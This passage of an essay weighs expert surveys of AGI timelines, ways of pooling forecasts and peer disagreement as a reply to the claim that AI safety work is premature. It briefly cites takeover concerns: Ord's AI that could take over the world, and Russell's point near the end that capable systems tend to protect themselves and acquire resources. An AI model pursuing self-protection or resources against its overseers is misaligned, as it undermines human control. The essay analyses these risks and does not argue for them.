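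A third suggestion is that people took full automation to mean that employers had replaced their workers, which could happen decades after it became possible. The definition in the 2023 survey rules this out with the words "Think feasibility, not adoption", but people can miss an instruction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, also reads it this way, describing the full-automation estimate as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment". If forecasting specialists can read the question this way, some respondents hurrying through a questionnaire probably did too. Their answers would not be contradictory, because they would have been forecasting a different and later event.

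The remaining possible explanation is the order of the questions. Before respondents estimated when all jobs would be automated, they had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be, and then an occupation they expected to be among the last. In 2016, the median date they gave for a 50% chance of automating this last occupation was 100 years away. A person who has just written "100 years" for one job can't sensibly write "40 years" for all jobs. The people forecasting HLMI weren't prompted to think about the hardest case. The 2018 survey of conference attendees is consistent with this explanation, because its respondents expected much of the wait to be for the last tenth of human tasks.

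The order of the questions and the confusion with adoption seem to be the better explanations, and both may contribute. To separate them, a survey would have to change one feature at a time, for example by asking some people about full automation without first mentioning any particular job. The researchers were still unsure of the cause after the fourth survey, according to Portfolio.hu.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, treats the questions about tasks (HLMI) and occupations (full automation) as two wordings of one question and pools the answers with equal weight. Pooling the 2023 answers gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He argues that Grace and colleagues have no principled reason to keep HLMI and full automation apart, since they already average the fixed-year and fixed-probability answers. He also worries that two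 separate results let readers choose the one they like. Among twenty works citing the 2023 survey, he found six that gave only the HLMI date, one that gave both dates, and none that gave only the later date for full automation.

Pooling makes it harder to cherry-pick, but it doesn't reveal what researchers really think. If those who gave late dates were thinking of adoption, an average over both questions mixes forecasts of two events. If the order of the questions caused the gap, the average depends on how much weight the analyst gives each version, and nothing in the answers shows that equal weights are right. Adamczewski is only moderately confident that pooling is an improvement. In a footnote, he allows that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable".

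### How unstable answers affect the case against "too early"

The reply to the "too early" objection relies on researchers giving AGI something like a 10% chance of arriving within one or two decades. That estimate is fairly similar whether the question asks for years or probabilities. In 2016, the median respondent who named years put a 10% chance of HLMI 15 years away, and the median respondent who gave probabilities put the chance at 10% within 20 years. The evidence for a 10% chance within one decade is weaker, because the median respondent who gave probabilities put that chance at only 1%. In the 2023 answers that Adamczewski tabulates, the 10% chance was 5 years away under one wording and 10 years away under the other.

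In the 2016 survey, the typical researcher saw a one-in-ten chance of human-level AI within twenty years when the question was about tasks, but a chance of one in ten thousand when it was about occupations. An advocate of early work can quote the first figure accurately and a critic can quote the second, but neither can claim to have found the single probability that experts assign.

The pooled forecast complicates this, because it gave full automation a 10% chance within 20 years even in 2016. The pooled figure is a mean, while the 0.01% is a median. If nine people say 0% and a tenth says 100%, the mean is 10% and the median is zero. The answers about full automation are distributed roughly like this. In the 2023 data, Adamczewski finds that a large majority gave very low probabilities for 2040 and 2060, while a minority gave high ones.

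The reply from disagreement relies on that minority. Even on the question that produces the latest dates, about 15% of the 2023 respondents gave full automation at least a 10% chance within ten years, whether they were asked for years or probabilities. Researchers also disagreed when they answered an identical question, so the wording doesn't create the disagreement. When Grace and colleagues asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years, the middle 70% of answers ran from 4% to 75%.

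Advocates can also use the inconsistency to answer the objection. Anyone who cites experts to dismiss AGI as too distant to worry about needs those experts to be reliably confident that it is distant. The 0.01% figure would show that confidence if it were a settled judgment, but similar researchers gave a figure a thousand times higher when the question mentioned tasks. The chance of full automation must logically be at least as high as the chance of HLMI, so one of the figures has to change, but this doesn't tell us which. A critic might say that the occupation questions made people think harder, so the later dates are the considered ones. An advocate might answer that those questions made people focus on the single hardest job, or that people misread them as questions about adoption.

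When one of two candidate probabilities is very small, their average depends mostly on the larger one unless there is a strong reason to reject it. If a reader thinks the two figures are equally likely to reflect what researchers know, her estimate is the average, about 5%. If she gives the 10% figure only a one-in-ten chance of being the better guide, her estimate is still about 1%. To get below 0.1%, she would have to be roughly 99% sure that the HLMI answers are misleading.

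All of this assumes that at least one of the answers reflects some knowledge, and the inconsistency between them suggests that perhaps neither does. People who had worked out a view of when AI would surpass human workers should give about the same date however the question is worded. Many respondents hadn't worked one out. When the 2016 survey asked how much they had thought about when HLMI or something similar would be developed, 33% said "a little" or "very little", and 39% said "a lot" or "a great deal", according to Grace and colleagues. The 10% in a fixed-probability question also comes from the questionnaire, and respondents have to give a year for it even if they had never thought in those terms.

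The wording of a question especially affects estimates of small probabilities. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Their estimates differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked, and were much lower when the question included examples of the odds of other rare events. The effect may be smaller for AI researchers, who are more used to numbers and know the subject better, but it is still a reason not to treat an estimate of 0.01% or 10% as a measurement.

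A critic can therefore agree that nobody knows when AGI will arrive and still deny that the surveys show respondents had thought carefully about a 10% chance of early arrival. An advocate of early preparation who argues from that 10% needs a reason to believe it other than that respondents wrote a year next to it.

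## Why should disagreement between experts make an onlooker uncertain?

A forecast that combines many people's answers can be spread over many years because each person is unsure of the date, or because people are fairly sure of different dates. The combined curve can look much the same in both cases. If every researcher were certain of her own date and no two dates matched, an onlooker would still have good reason to be unsure.

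### How the 2016 survey combined its forecasts

Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma curve, a standard curve for waiting times, to the three points that each person gave. Two numbers determine the curve, one for its shape and one for how far it stretches over the years (its scale). Two numbers usually can't make a curve pass through three points, so the researchers used least squares, choosing the curve that minimised the sum of the squared gaps between its probabilities and the person's. For example, someone who gave the median answers for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would have 10%, 50% and 90% dates 15, 40 and 100 years away. A gamma curve with shape 2 and a scale of 24 years comes close, with 13%, 50% and 92% at those dates.

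They then averaged the curves. If *F*ⱼ(*t*) is the chance that person *j* gives to arrival within *t* years, the pooled chance for *n* people is

*F*(*t*) = [*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)] / *n*

Each respondent gets equal weight. The result, which statisticians call a mixture, is the forecast you would make if you believed the whole curve of one respondent picked at random, without knowing which one.

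The curve-fitting distorts some answers. In one example from Adamczewski, a respondent to the 2023 survey gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gives 99.98%. He estimates that the fit is extremely poor for more than 15% of the answers. A gamma curve also climbs to 100% eventually, so it can't represent someone who thinks the event may never happen. But the pooled forecast hardly changed when Adamczewski used curves that pass through all three points, and it depends much more on how the curves are combined.

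Statisticians can split the width of a mixture into its two sources. Let μⱼ be the mean arrival time on person *j*'s curve, and σⱼ² its variance, which measures how unsure she is. If μ is the average of everyone's means, the variance of the pooled arrival time *T* is

Var(*T*) = average of σⱼ² + average of (μⱼ − μ)²

The average of σⱼ² measures the experts' own uncertainty, and the average of (μⱼ − μ)² measures the disagreement between them. Suppose one forecaster expects AGI in 20 years and another in 60, each with a standard deviation of 10 years. Their own uncertainty adds 100 to the variance and their disagreement adds 400, so the pooled standard deviation is the square root of 500, or about 22 years. Two forecasters who both expected AGI in 40 years, with a standard deviation of 22, would produce almost the same total. If an onlooker found out which forecaster in the first pair was right,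 her standard deviation would fall from about 22 years to 10. She couldn't reduce her uncertainty this way with the second pair, because their forecasts are the same.

Both sources of uncertainty are large in the real surveys. Among the 2023 respondents who named years for HLMI, the median answers in Adamczewski's tables were 5 years for a 10% chance and 50 years for a 90% chance, a span of 45 years. The middle 70% of these respondents' dates for a 50% chance covered a similar span, from 7 to 50 years. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* plots individual respondents' curves from the previous round and notes that all but a few combinations of date and probability were roughly endorsed by someone.

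Readers can easily miss this spread because the published charts show a narrow 95% band around the pooled curve. The band shows how precisely the survey estimated the average. Adamczewski points out that a band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire chart.

Some of the measured disagreement comes from the wording of the questions and, as *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) notes, from the definition of AGI a survey uses. Removing these effects would reduce the measured disagreement, but it wouldn't give an onlooker more reason to think the experts are well informed.

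### One forecaster in ten

Suppose ten experts estimate the chance of AGI within ten years. One says 50% and the other nine say 1%. Grace and colleagues' method takes the arithmetic mean at each year, which here is (50 + 9 × 1) / 10 = 5.9%. The expert who said 50% contributes 5 of those 5.9 percentage points. The median is 1%, and it would still be 1% if that expert had said 99%.

Another common method takes the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p* / (1 − *p*), so one of the ten forecasts becomes odds of 1 and the other nine become odds of 1/99. Multiplying all ten and taking the tenth root gives odds of about 0.016, which is a probability of 1.6%.

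The table shows how each method responds when the doubters change their minds.

| Ten forecasts | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 50%, nine of 1% | 5.9% | 1% | 1.6% |
| One of 50%, nine of 0.1% | 5.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| One of 50%, eight of 1%, one of 0% | 5.8% | 1% | 0% |

The arithmetic mean barely changes when nine people lower their forecasts from 1% to 0.1%, though they have become ten times more doubtful. The geometric mean fully reflects that change, but a single answer of 0% brings it to 0%, whatever everyone else answered. Many survey respondents wrote 0% or 100%, so Adamczewski could not apply the geometric mean to the 2023 answers without adjusting them. When he capped the extreme answers at odds of about one to ten, the geometric mean roughly matched the arithmetic one. In effect, the arithmetic mean treats every forecast below about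 10% as if it were 10%. He thinks this goes too far, since the questionnaire asked people for their 10% and 90% dates.

He used the median for his own analysis, though he rated his confidence that this is an improvement as "very low". In every case he compared, the median gave a lower chance than the mean in the early years and a higher chance later. The choice therefore matters for the "too early" objection, which is about the early years.

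### Choosing a pooling rule

Franz Dietrich summarises results that single out the arithmetic mean, weighted or unweighted, as the pooling rule if the group's probability for an event may depend only on the members' probabilities for that event. Geometric pooling rules have a different virtue, external Bayesianity, which means the group gets the same answer whether its members pool their opinions before or after they take in shared evidence.

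The arithmetic mean can fail this test badly. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 1% chance of arriving within ten years and another gives it 50%. They then see a result that both consider ten times as likely if AGI is that close as if it isn't. If each updates first, they reach 9% and 91%, and the average is 50%. If they average first, they start from 25.5% and reach 77%. The geometric mean of odds gives 50% in either order.

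In 2014, Ville Satopää and colleagues also compared pooling rules on 69 geopolitical questions whose outcomes could be checked, using answers from about 1,300 forecasters. The geometric mean of odds was more accurate than the arithmetic mean or the median. But a rule that works on geopolitical questions, where forecasters see much the same news, may not work when forecasters start from different theories.

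*Average probabilities, not log odds* defends using the arithmetic mean when someone has heard 1% from one expert and 10% from another and doesn't know which to trust. If exactly one of several forecasters is right and each is equally likely to be that one, the arithmetic mean is the correct probability. Someone deciding how much to spend on a precaution also needs this figure to calculate her expected loss. *Opinion Pooling*, a survey of the philosophical literature, likewise judges rules for combining opinions partly by the epistemic and practical goals they serve.

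Forecasts of AGI seem closer to this case than to the geopolitical questions. Researchers disagree about whether existing methods can reach human-level AI or new ideas are needed, and the truth probably isn't halfway between. Geometric pooling of whole forecasts can give strange results here. If the earlier forecasts of 20 and 60 years are bell curves, their geometric pool is a bell curve centred on 40 years with a standard deviation of only 10, which doesn't reflect the disagreement. It gives AGI a 68% chance of arriving in 30 to 50 years, though each forecaster gives that only a 16% chance.

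The arithmetic mean is therefore the better default for an onlooker who wants to know how unsure to be. However, it gives the lone 50% full weight even if the forecaster thought about the question for only ten seconds. Anyone who quotes a pooled chance of early AGI should also say how many people it depends on.

### Why an onlooker shouldn't pick a side

Philosophers call two people epistemic peers on a question if they are about equally well informed and equally good at judging it. David Christensen gives a well-known example in *Epistemology of Disagreement: The Good News* (2007). Two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic work out each diner's share of a restaurant bill, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Christensen thinks each should now be much less confident in their own answer, because nothing favours either one.

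The conciliatory position holds that disagreement should make you less confident in your own view. Adam Elga makes this precise in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), where he argues that your confidence that you are right should equal the chance you would have given beforehand to being right in a disagreement of this kind. If you disagree with a peer, that chance is one half.

Thomas Kelly defended the opposing, steadfast position in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005). He argued that what you should believe depends on the evidence and on how well you have judged it. If you judged it correctly and your peer did not, you needn't give up your conclusion merely because she disagrees. He later allowed that a peer's opinion should carry some weight alongside the original evidence, but still denied that peers must always move halfway towards each other's views.

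The dispute matters more to researchers than to onlookers. A researcher who has studied the evidence on AGI for years, and judged it well, could appeal to Kelly to justify keeping a narrow forecast. An onlooker who hasn't studied it has no judgement of her own to defend. If she adopts one expert's confident forecast, she needs some reason to think that this expert is more likely to be right than the others. Without one, even the steadfast view wouldn't justify her confidence.

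Toby Ord applies this reasoning to AGI in his Forethought essay, *Broad Timelines*. He argues that most people should have broad timelines, spread over a wide range of years, rather than short or long ones. To hold a narrow forecast, he says, you would have to think it very unlikely that some of your peers see the matter more clearly than you do, "when that actually happens half the time". He adds that these people come from different fields and no one person is well placed to judge all their evidence and rules of thumb.

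Ord's other reason is that many of the experts have broad forecasts themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, gives a 28% chance to the current American presidential term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after that and 24% to everything later. Ord also shows forecasts that Kokotajlo and two other researchers, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, made in 2023 for AI able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. The medians are far apart, but the curves have the same skewed shape and overlap considerably, and Ord says mixing the three would be a reasonable approach. In a 2023 collection by the research group Epoch AI, every forecast has an 80% interval at least fifty years wide. Ord's own forecast is for AI that doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its goals were wrong. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away.

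Not every expert fits this description. Ord quotes Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote in February 2025 that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly arrive by 2030. Amodei's forecast is narrow, so an onlooker's reason for a wider one has to come from his disagreement with people such as Erdil, whose median for the full automation of remote work is 2045.

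The forecasts Ord collects are for different events, so they somewhat exaggerate the disagreement. His conclusion also depends on combining the forecasts as a mixture, as the variance formula does. A geometric pool, by contrast, can be narrow however much the experts disagree. But a mixture suits his argument that any of these people might be the one who is right.

### Are the respondents peers, and are they independent?

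The survey respondents know how to build machine-learning systems, but forecasting AGI also requires views on the cost of computing, investment and how technologies have developed in the past. It isn't obvious that publishing a conference paper helps with those. In a discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, which presents the 2023 results, one participant observed that "expert" did not imply any special expertise about risk, and that very few respondents had thought at length about AI's long-term impacts. Many of the 2016 respondents had also given little thought to when HLMI would arrive.

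Disagreement between experts weakens the evidence that any of their dates is right, but it gives an onlooker no reason to prefer a narrower range. To narrow the range, she would have to identify better-informed people and find that they agreed. Seniority and citations didn't help identify such a group in 2016, and Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil, who have all studied the question closely, disagree with one another.

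A bigger problem for the arithmetic is that giving every expert equal weight is right only if they are all about equally independent of one another. If the nine experts who said 1% reached that figure separately from different evidence, their agreement counts for a lot. If all nine took it from the same influential professor, the onlooker has heard only two independent opinions, and weighting those equally gives a chance of 25.5% instead of 5.9%. The correction can also lower the estimate, because a cluster of early forecasts may come from a few people who read each other's work.

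The respondents probably weren't fully independent, though the surveys can't measure this. They went to the same conferences and worked with similar methods. In 2016, the dates they gave also varied with the region where they had studied. If that pattern is real, some respondents absorbed their expectations from the people around them. A researcher would have reason to trust her own date less if she learned that she would probably have named a much later one had she studied elsewhere.

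### Researchers who thought they agreed

More than half of the respondents AI Impacts asked in 2016 thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI. A few may have been right, since some forecasts have to be near the middle. But the forecasts differed so widely that more than half of the field can't have been close to any one date, unless "not much" covers a gap of several decades.

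The mistake isn't very surprising, since people often overestimate how many others share their opinions, and researchers may rarely have compared predicted dates with colleagues. Other answers to the survey suggest that some respondents thought insiders knew how far away AGI was and outsiders got it wrong. When asked which misunderstandings lay behind public concern about AI, 13 of the 74 people who described one said that the public underestimated how far away AGI was at the current rate of progress, while two said that the public overestimated it.

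A researcher who wrongly believes that her colleagues agree with her hasn't allowed for their disagreement, so on the conciliatory view her curve is too narrow. An onlooker can see all the answers, which the respondents could not, so she may reasonably be less sure than the typical respondent was. The mistake also counts slightly in favour of the data, because people who don't know what their colleagues think can't have copied their dates on purpose. They may still have picked up the same assumptions.

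### When an onlooker may discount the spread

An onlooker doesn't have to keep weighting every expert equally. Christensen describes a version of the restaurant case in which your friend's answer is $450 each, more than the whole bill. You may keep your own answer, because you can see that your friend's is absurd without relying on the arithmetic you disagree about. An onlooker could likewise ignore a forecaster who contradicts himself or misread the question. She could also give extra weight to people with access to unreleased AI systems, although they may have money at stake.

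Discounting a forecaster merely because his conclusion seems wrong is much harder to justify. Suppose the onlooker is convinced by Andrew Ng's argument that human-level AI needs significantly different algorithms and ideas, so she sides with the nine experts who said 1%. To bring the pooled chance below 2%, she has to cut the lone forecaster's weight from 10% to about 2%. She must be 98% sure that his forecast is not the one to follow, though he has very likely heard Ng's argument and either rejects it or expects the new ideas to come soon. To justify that confidence, Ng's argument would have to show how long the new ideas will take, and it did not.

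## How does uncertainty about the date defeat the claim that it is too early?

Whether it is too early to prepare for something depends on how long the preparation takes. If AGI is sixty years away and safety research needs twenty, researchers could wait forty years and still finish in time. If the research needs seventy, they are already late. So people who call concern about AGI premature because AGI is distant are making a claim about how long the preparation will take.

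### The argument, premise by premise

The reply to them has two premises and a conclusion:

1. AGI's distance is a good reason to call preparation premature only if the evidence justifies high confidence that AGI will not arrive within the lead time.
2. The evidence does not justify that much confidence.
3. Therefore AGI's distance is not a good reason to call preparation premature.

The argument has the valid form "A only if B; not B; therefore not A", so anyone who accepts both premises and denies the conclusion contradicts herself.

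The argument shows only that nobody can yet know it is too early to prepare for AGI. AGI may still be two centuries away, in which case today's preparation is premature. The argument doesn't show that AGI is near, or that any particular piece of work is worthwhile.

Disagreement among experts supports the claim that the evidence doesn't justify confidence, because an onlooker has no better evidence than theirs. How strongly it supports that claim depends on how long preparation takes. The gamma curve that roughly fits the median 2016 answers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) gives it a 2% chance of arriving within five years, 7% within ten, 20% within twenty and 36% within thirty. An objector who accepts this curve can be 98% sure that HLMI won't arrive before preparation is finished if she thinks preparation takes five years, but only 64% sure if she thinks it takes thirty.

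### Versions that rely on surveys

Some popular versions of the argument begin with a poll. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) reports that leading AI scientists strongly expect HLMI this century but think its date is very hard to predict. The charity evaluator GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* cites surveys in which many researchers gave a substantial probability to HLMI arriving within ten to forty years.

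An article on the news site Pressenza says that most AI researchers at a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico guessed that human-level AI would arrive before 2060. It argues that the necessary safety research may take decades, so it is prudent to start now. This argument depends on the researchers' central guess being roughly right, as does the conclusion that Müller and Bostrom drew from their poll.

Müller and Bostrom themselves wrote that they aimed to "gauge the perception" of experts, not to obtain well-founded predictions. Their fallback argument was that they knew of no compelling reason to expect AI progress to halt or superintelligence to be good for humanity. That argument doesn't depend on a poll, but it doesn't address timing either. Progress could continue and still take three hundred years, so someone who thinks it is too early to start preparing could accept the argument.

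Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, draws a more cautious conclusion from the same poll. He warns of small samples, selection bias and, above all, the unreliability of the opinions themselves, and says that no strong conclusion can be drawn from such surveys. He thinks they weakly suggest that, without better data or analysis, it may be reasonable to give human-level AI a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by mid-century and a non-trivial chance of arriving much sooner or much later. He thinks the topic deserves at least a closer look.

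Bostrom gave late arrival more probability than the respondents did. Their median answers left a 10% chance that HLMI would still not exist in 2075, and he thought 10% was too low even for 2100. This does not weaken his case, which needs only some real chance of early arrival. He also wrote that the risks of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design ever better AI systems, would deserve the utmost seriousness even if we knew its probability was only "moderately small".

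### Versions that rely on other grounds

Luke Muehlhauser, who then headed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the surveys little weight in *When Will AI Be Created?* (2013), a post on the MIRI website, because he thought most of them had sampled too many enthusiasts. He started from a 2009 conversation in which the MIRI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky expected self-improving AI within one to ten decades, while the computer scientist Scott Aaronson found "a few thousand years" more reasonable. Muehlhauser accepted that we needn't worry about AI now if we could be fairly confident that it was thousands of years away, but he denied that anyone could be. We can't predict from hardware trends when somebody will write the software, and software improves unevenly. A breakthrough in neuroscience or a race between governments could speed up progress, and a social collapse could stop it.

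Muehlhauser concluded that it was unreasonable to be 70% confident either that AI was less than 30 years away or that it was more than 100 years away. The chance of arrival must therefore be below 70% within 30 years and above 30% within 100 years. These limits rule out a confident forecast of a few thousand years, but they allow a forecaster to give AI no chance in the next 30 years and a 35% chance within a century. If preparation takes 30 years, she can respect both limits and still say it is too early to prepare. To refute her, Muehlhauser would have needed to set a minimum for the chance of arrival within 30 years, and he didn't.

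*AI Researchers On AI Risk* quotes Stuart Russell's answer to people who saw no conceivable risk from AI "for centuries to come". He reminded them that on 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as moonshine. The next day Leo Szilard thought of the neutron-induced chain reaction. The story illustrates that a leading expert's failure to see a route to a technology may prove little. But it is a hand-picked case, and nearly twelve years passed between Szilard's idea and the first atomic explosion.

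Russell addressed the objection more directly after Oren Etzioni published a survey in 2016 asking AI researchers when superintelligence would arrive. In the survey, 67.5% of respondents, including Russell, chose "more than 25 years". Etzioni called that "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts considered AI a threat. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied that by this reasoning we should also ignore climate change. They added that Bostrom's case never depended on superintelligence being imminent. Etzioni's question also couldn't measure confidence, so a researcher who saw a 20% chance of superintelligence within 25 years would sensibly have chosen the same answer as one who saw no chance.

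In the slides for his talk *AI: The Story So Far*, Russell asked when exactly we should start worrying about an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2066. The example shows that a distant danger can call for early work if the work takes long enough, but it doesn't address uncertainty, because the asteroid's date is known. Andrew Ng compared the concern about AI to overpopulation on Mars. Russell replied that it was more as if we were spending billions on moving humanity to Mars with no plan for what to breathe.

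In 2016, Holden Karnofsky led Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that was about to make AI risk a priority. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) gave "transformative AI" at least a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years. He meant AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, which might not require the full range of human abilities. He was fairly confident that the most thorough investigation possible would also put the chance at 10% or more, and highly confident that it would put it at 1% or more.

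Karnofsky found the surveys consistent with his estimate, but he suspected that most respondents had answered off the cuff. He gave more weight to long discussions with three early-career researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. With three colleagues, they had been listing the core open problems in AI, meaning kinds of reasoning that people can do but researchers had not yet reproduced. The list was not clearly long, many of the problems might have overlapping solutions, and none clearly required decades of trial and error. Together, the participants' estimates pointed to a chance of at least 10%.

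Karnofsky's estimate supports the argument better than a lack of confidence would, because he looked for obstacles that would have ruled out early arrival and found none. But outsiders could not check his estimate. His advisers were friends rather than a representative sample, the conversations were undocumented, and he did not expect his account to be highly convincing. Open Philanthropy later described the view that AI had a reasonable chance of causing such a transition within decades as "very contentious".

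Yann LeCun, a leading researcher on neural networks, said that research on controlling superintelligent AI was premature because nobody knew what form such AI would take. Max Tegmark answered in 2017, in IEEE Spectrum's *Max Tegmark on Superintelligent AI, Cosmic Apocalypse, and Life 3.0*, that not knowing quite what will go wrong is no reason not to think about it. Uncertainty about dates would not refute LeCun's objection, because he was questioning the usefulness of the work.

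### Recent restatements

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who now leads MIRI, restate the argument in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They mainly argue that not knowing the date is different from knowing that it is distant. They note that when Szilard warned the American government about nuclear weapons in 1939, he could not have said that the first bomb would be ready in six years. They conclude that humanity should react soon, but this also depends on their claim that smarter-than-human AI is lethally dangerous, which they treat as known. A reader who doubts that claim can accept their argument about dates and still reject the urgency.

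The philosopher Richard Chappell gives a fuller argument in *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*. He argues that humanity will develop artificial superintelligence sooner or later, and that reasonable uncertainty should allow at least a 1% chance of this within five years. He thinks the stakes are so high that we can't be confident humanity would survive long afterward. In his view, we should not neglect credible near-term risks of extinction or of humanity losing control of its future, and even a 1% chance of developing a technology within a decade that we might not survive is such a risk. He concludes that AI risk warrants urgent investigation and precautions, but doesn't specify which precautions.

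Chappell does not rely on a survey. He also goes beyond refuting the objection to recommend action, which requires his claims about the stakes and which risks deserve attention. One commenter replied that even if the 1% figure were right, safety work would be a poor use of effort, since companies and governments already take AI risk seriously and nobody can study a technology that doesn't exist. Chappell's claims about dates and stakes don't address that reply.

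### Uncertainty also counts against confidence that AGI is near

Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Soares all say that nobody can be confident that AGI is close, just as nobody can be confident that it is far off. A critic might infer that the two kinds of uncertainty cancel out and leave no reason to do anything.

Early preparation doesn't require confidence that AGI is near. The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* compares a modest investment in safety research to home insurance. People insure their houses without expecting a fire, because they think the chance of one is non-negligible.

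A simple calculation shows how large a chance is enough. Suppose some preparation costs *C*, prevents an expected loss of *B* if AGI arrives within the lead time, and achieves nothing otherwise. If *p* is the chance that AGI arrives within the lead time, preparing is worth the cost on average when

*p* × *B* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / *B*

If *B* is a hundred times *C*, any chance above 1% that AGI will arrive in time is enough to justify preparing. Someone who is 90% sure that it won't should still prepare, because the remaining 10% is ten times the threshold. An objector who dismisses this preparation because AGI is distant must be at least 99% sure, so that is what "high confidence" in the original argument has to mean here.

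The critic's point still limits what advocates can ask for. A measure that costs half of what it would save is worthwhile only if the chance of AGI arriving within the lead time is above 50%, and nobody who stresses uncertainty can claim to know that it is. The insurance comparison therefore supports cheap research much better than sweeping restrictions on AI, unless the restrictions would prevent a proportionally larger loss.

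The calculation also leaves out the option of waiting to learn more and the possibility that early action does harm. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the 2016 companion to his forecast, Karnofsky thought publicity about AI risk had already contributed to inaccurate media coverage, which could encourage premature or counterproductive regulation. He also considered it quite plausible that transformative AI was more than a hundred years away, and admitted that work on such a distant technology "could easily be futile". If he had thought the chance of it arriving within twenty years was negligible, rather than 10%, he would still have made AI a focus area, but a less urgent one.

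### Does the argument make every remote danger urgent?

A critic can object that the argument proves too much. If a danger were urgent just because nobody could rule it out, we would have to prepare for hundreds of imaginable disasters, including the arrival of hostile aliens within twenty years.

Ignorance alone doesn't determine a probability. Suppose someone is sure that AGI will arrive within 200 years but has no idea when, so she spreads her probability evenly over the period. She then gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in the next 20 years. If she uses a period of 2,000 years instead, the chance falls to 1%, and with 20,000 years it falls to 0.1%. She is equally ignorant of the date within each period, so she needs some evidence to choose which period to use.

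Very large stakes make the problem worse. If *B* is human extinction, *C* / *B* is so small that almost any probability exceeds it. Philosophers call the extreme case Pascal's Mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises an astronomical reward in return. However unlikely you think he is to keep his promise, he can offer a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look worthwhile.

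Karnofsky still criticised arguments for work on AI risk that resembled Pascal's Mugging, as he had before. He wrote that being unable to prove that a probability is very low does not show that it is reasonably high. He thought his own estimate of 10% was different because it came from an investigation that could have lowered it. He would have given a much lower figure if the advisers' list of open problems had been longer and more varied, or if they had thought early arrival less likely. To check that 10% was not just the lowest number he could imagine, he compared it with his estimates for other technologies. He gave meat grown from stem cells no more than a 5% chance of competing with ordinary meat within twenty years, and gave the same chance to a highly effective drug against a broad range of cancers.

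Chappell's claim that "reasonable uncertainty" should allow a 1% chance within five years looks like the kind of inference Karnofsky rejected, unless Chappell supplies evidence for the number. The discussion under Chappell's essay contains some evidence. One critic there assumed that any single decade has far less than a 1% chance of producing superintelligence. A reply argued that the chance is higher than in a typical decade when a decade follows extraordinary and surprising progress and a fair number of experts think continued progress could soon produce superintelligence.

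Another participant made a rough calculation. If AGI has a 25% chance of arriving in the next hundred years, an even spread gives each decade 2.5%, and dividing that by five to be cautious leaves 0.5% for the next decade. He thought a 0.5% chance was still worth worrying about. But 0.5% over ten years is about 0.25% over five, a quarter of the minimum in Chappell's premise. The 25% is also an assumption, so the calculation only converts a chance over a century into one over a decade and can't establish either.

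A critic in the same discussion pointed out that 1.2 billion people, including many professors and scientists, believe in Hinduism. He asked whether everyone else must therefore give its account of the universe more than a 1% chance, since the stakes there are also very large. The reply was that near-term AGI, unlike supernatural claims, doesn't conflict with any known law of physics. Leading companies in the field are spending enormous sums trying to build it, and even well-known sceptics such as LeCun often give informal estimates of about twenty years. These facts don't give an exact probability, but they are evidence specific to AGI, and there is no comparable evidence for an alien invasion.

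The critic also objected that nobody can test such small probabilities. If AGI doesn't arrive in the next decade, someone who gave it a 2% chance and someone who gave it 0.002% can both say they were right. He is correct that this outcome would barely favour either estimate. But the sceptic's 0.002% is as hard to test as the advocate's 2%, and if preparation is worthwhile at 1%, the sceptic has to be confident that the chance is lower than that to dismiss it.

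Some other remote dangers do pass both tests, because there is evidence that they could happen and the stakes are large enough to justify the cost of preparing. The argument implies that they deserve early work too. For example, astronomers already search for asteroids that might hit the Earth, although a catastrophic impact this century is very unlikely.

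## Did the surveyed researchers themselves think that work should start early?

The reply to the "too early" objection uses researchers' forecasts, but a researcher could give AGI a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years and still see little point in safety research today. In the 2016 survey of machine-learning authors, most respondents thought the danger from AGI was a real problem, but most also rated work on it below work on other problems in AI.

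### The 2016 questions

Grace and colleagues showed some respondents a passage in which Stuart Russell explains why highly advanced AI might pose a risk. He is worried about machines that are very good at choosing actions that achieve a given objective, not about machine consciousness. That objective may not match human values, which are very hard to specify. Any sufficiently capable system will also tend to protect itself and acquire resources, because both help it succeed at its task.

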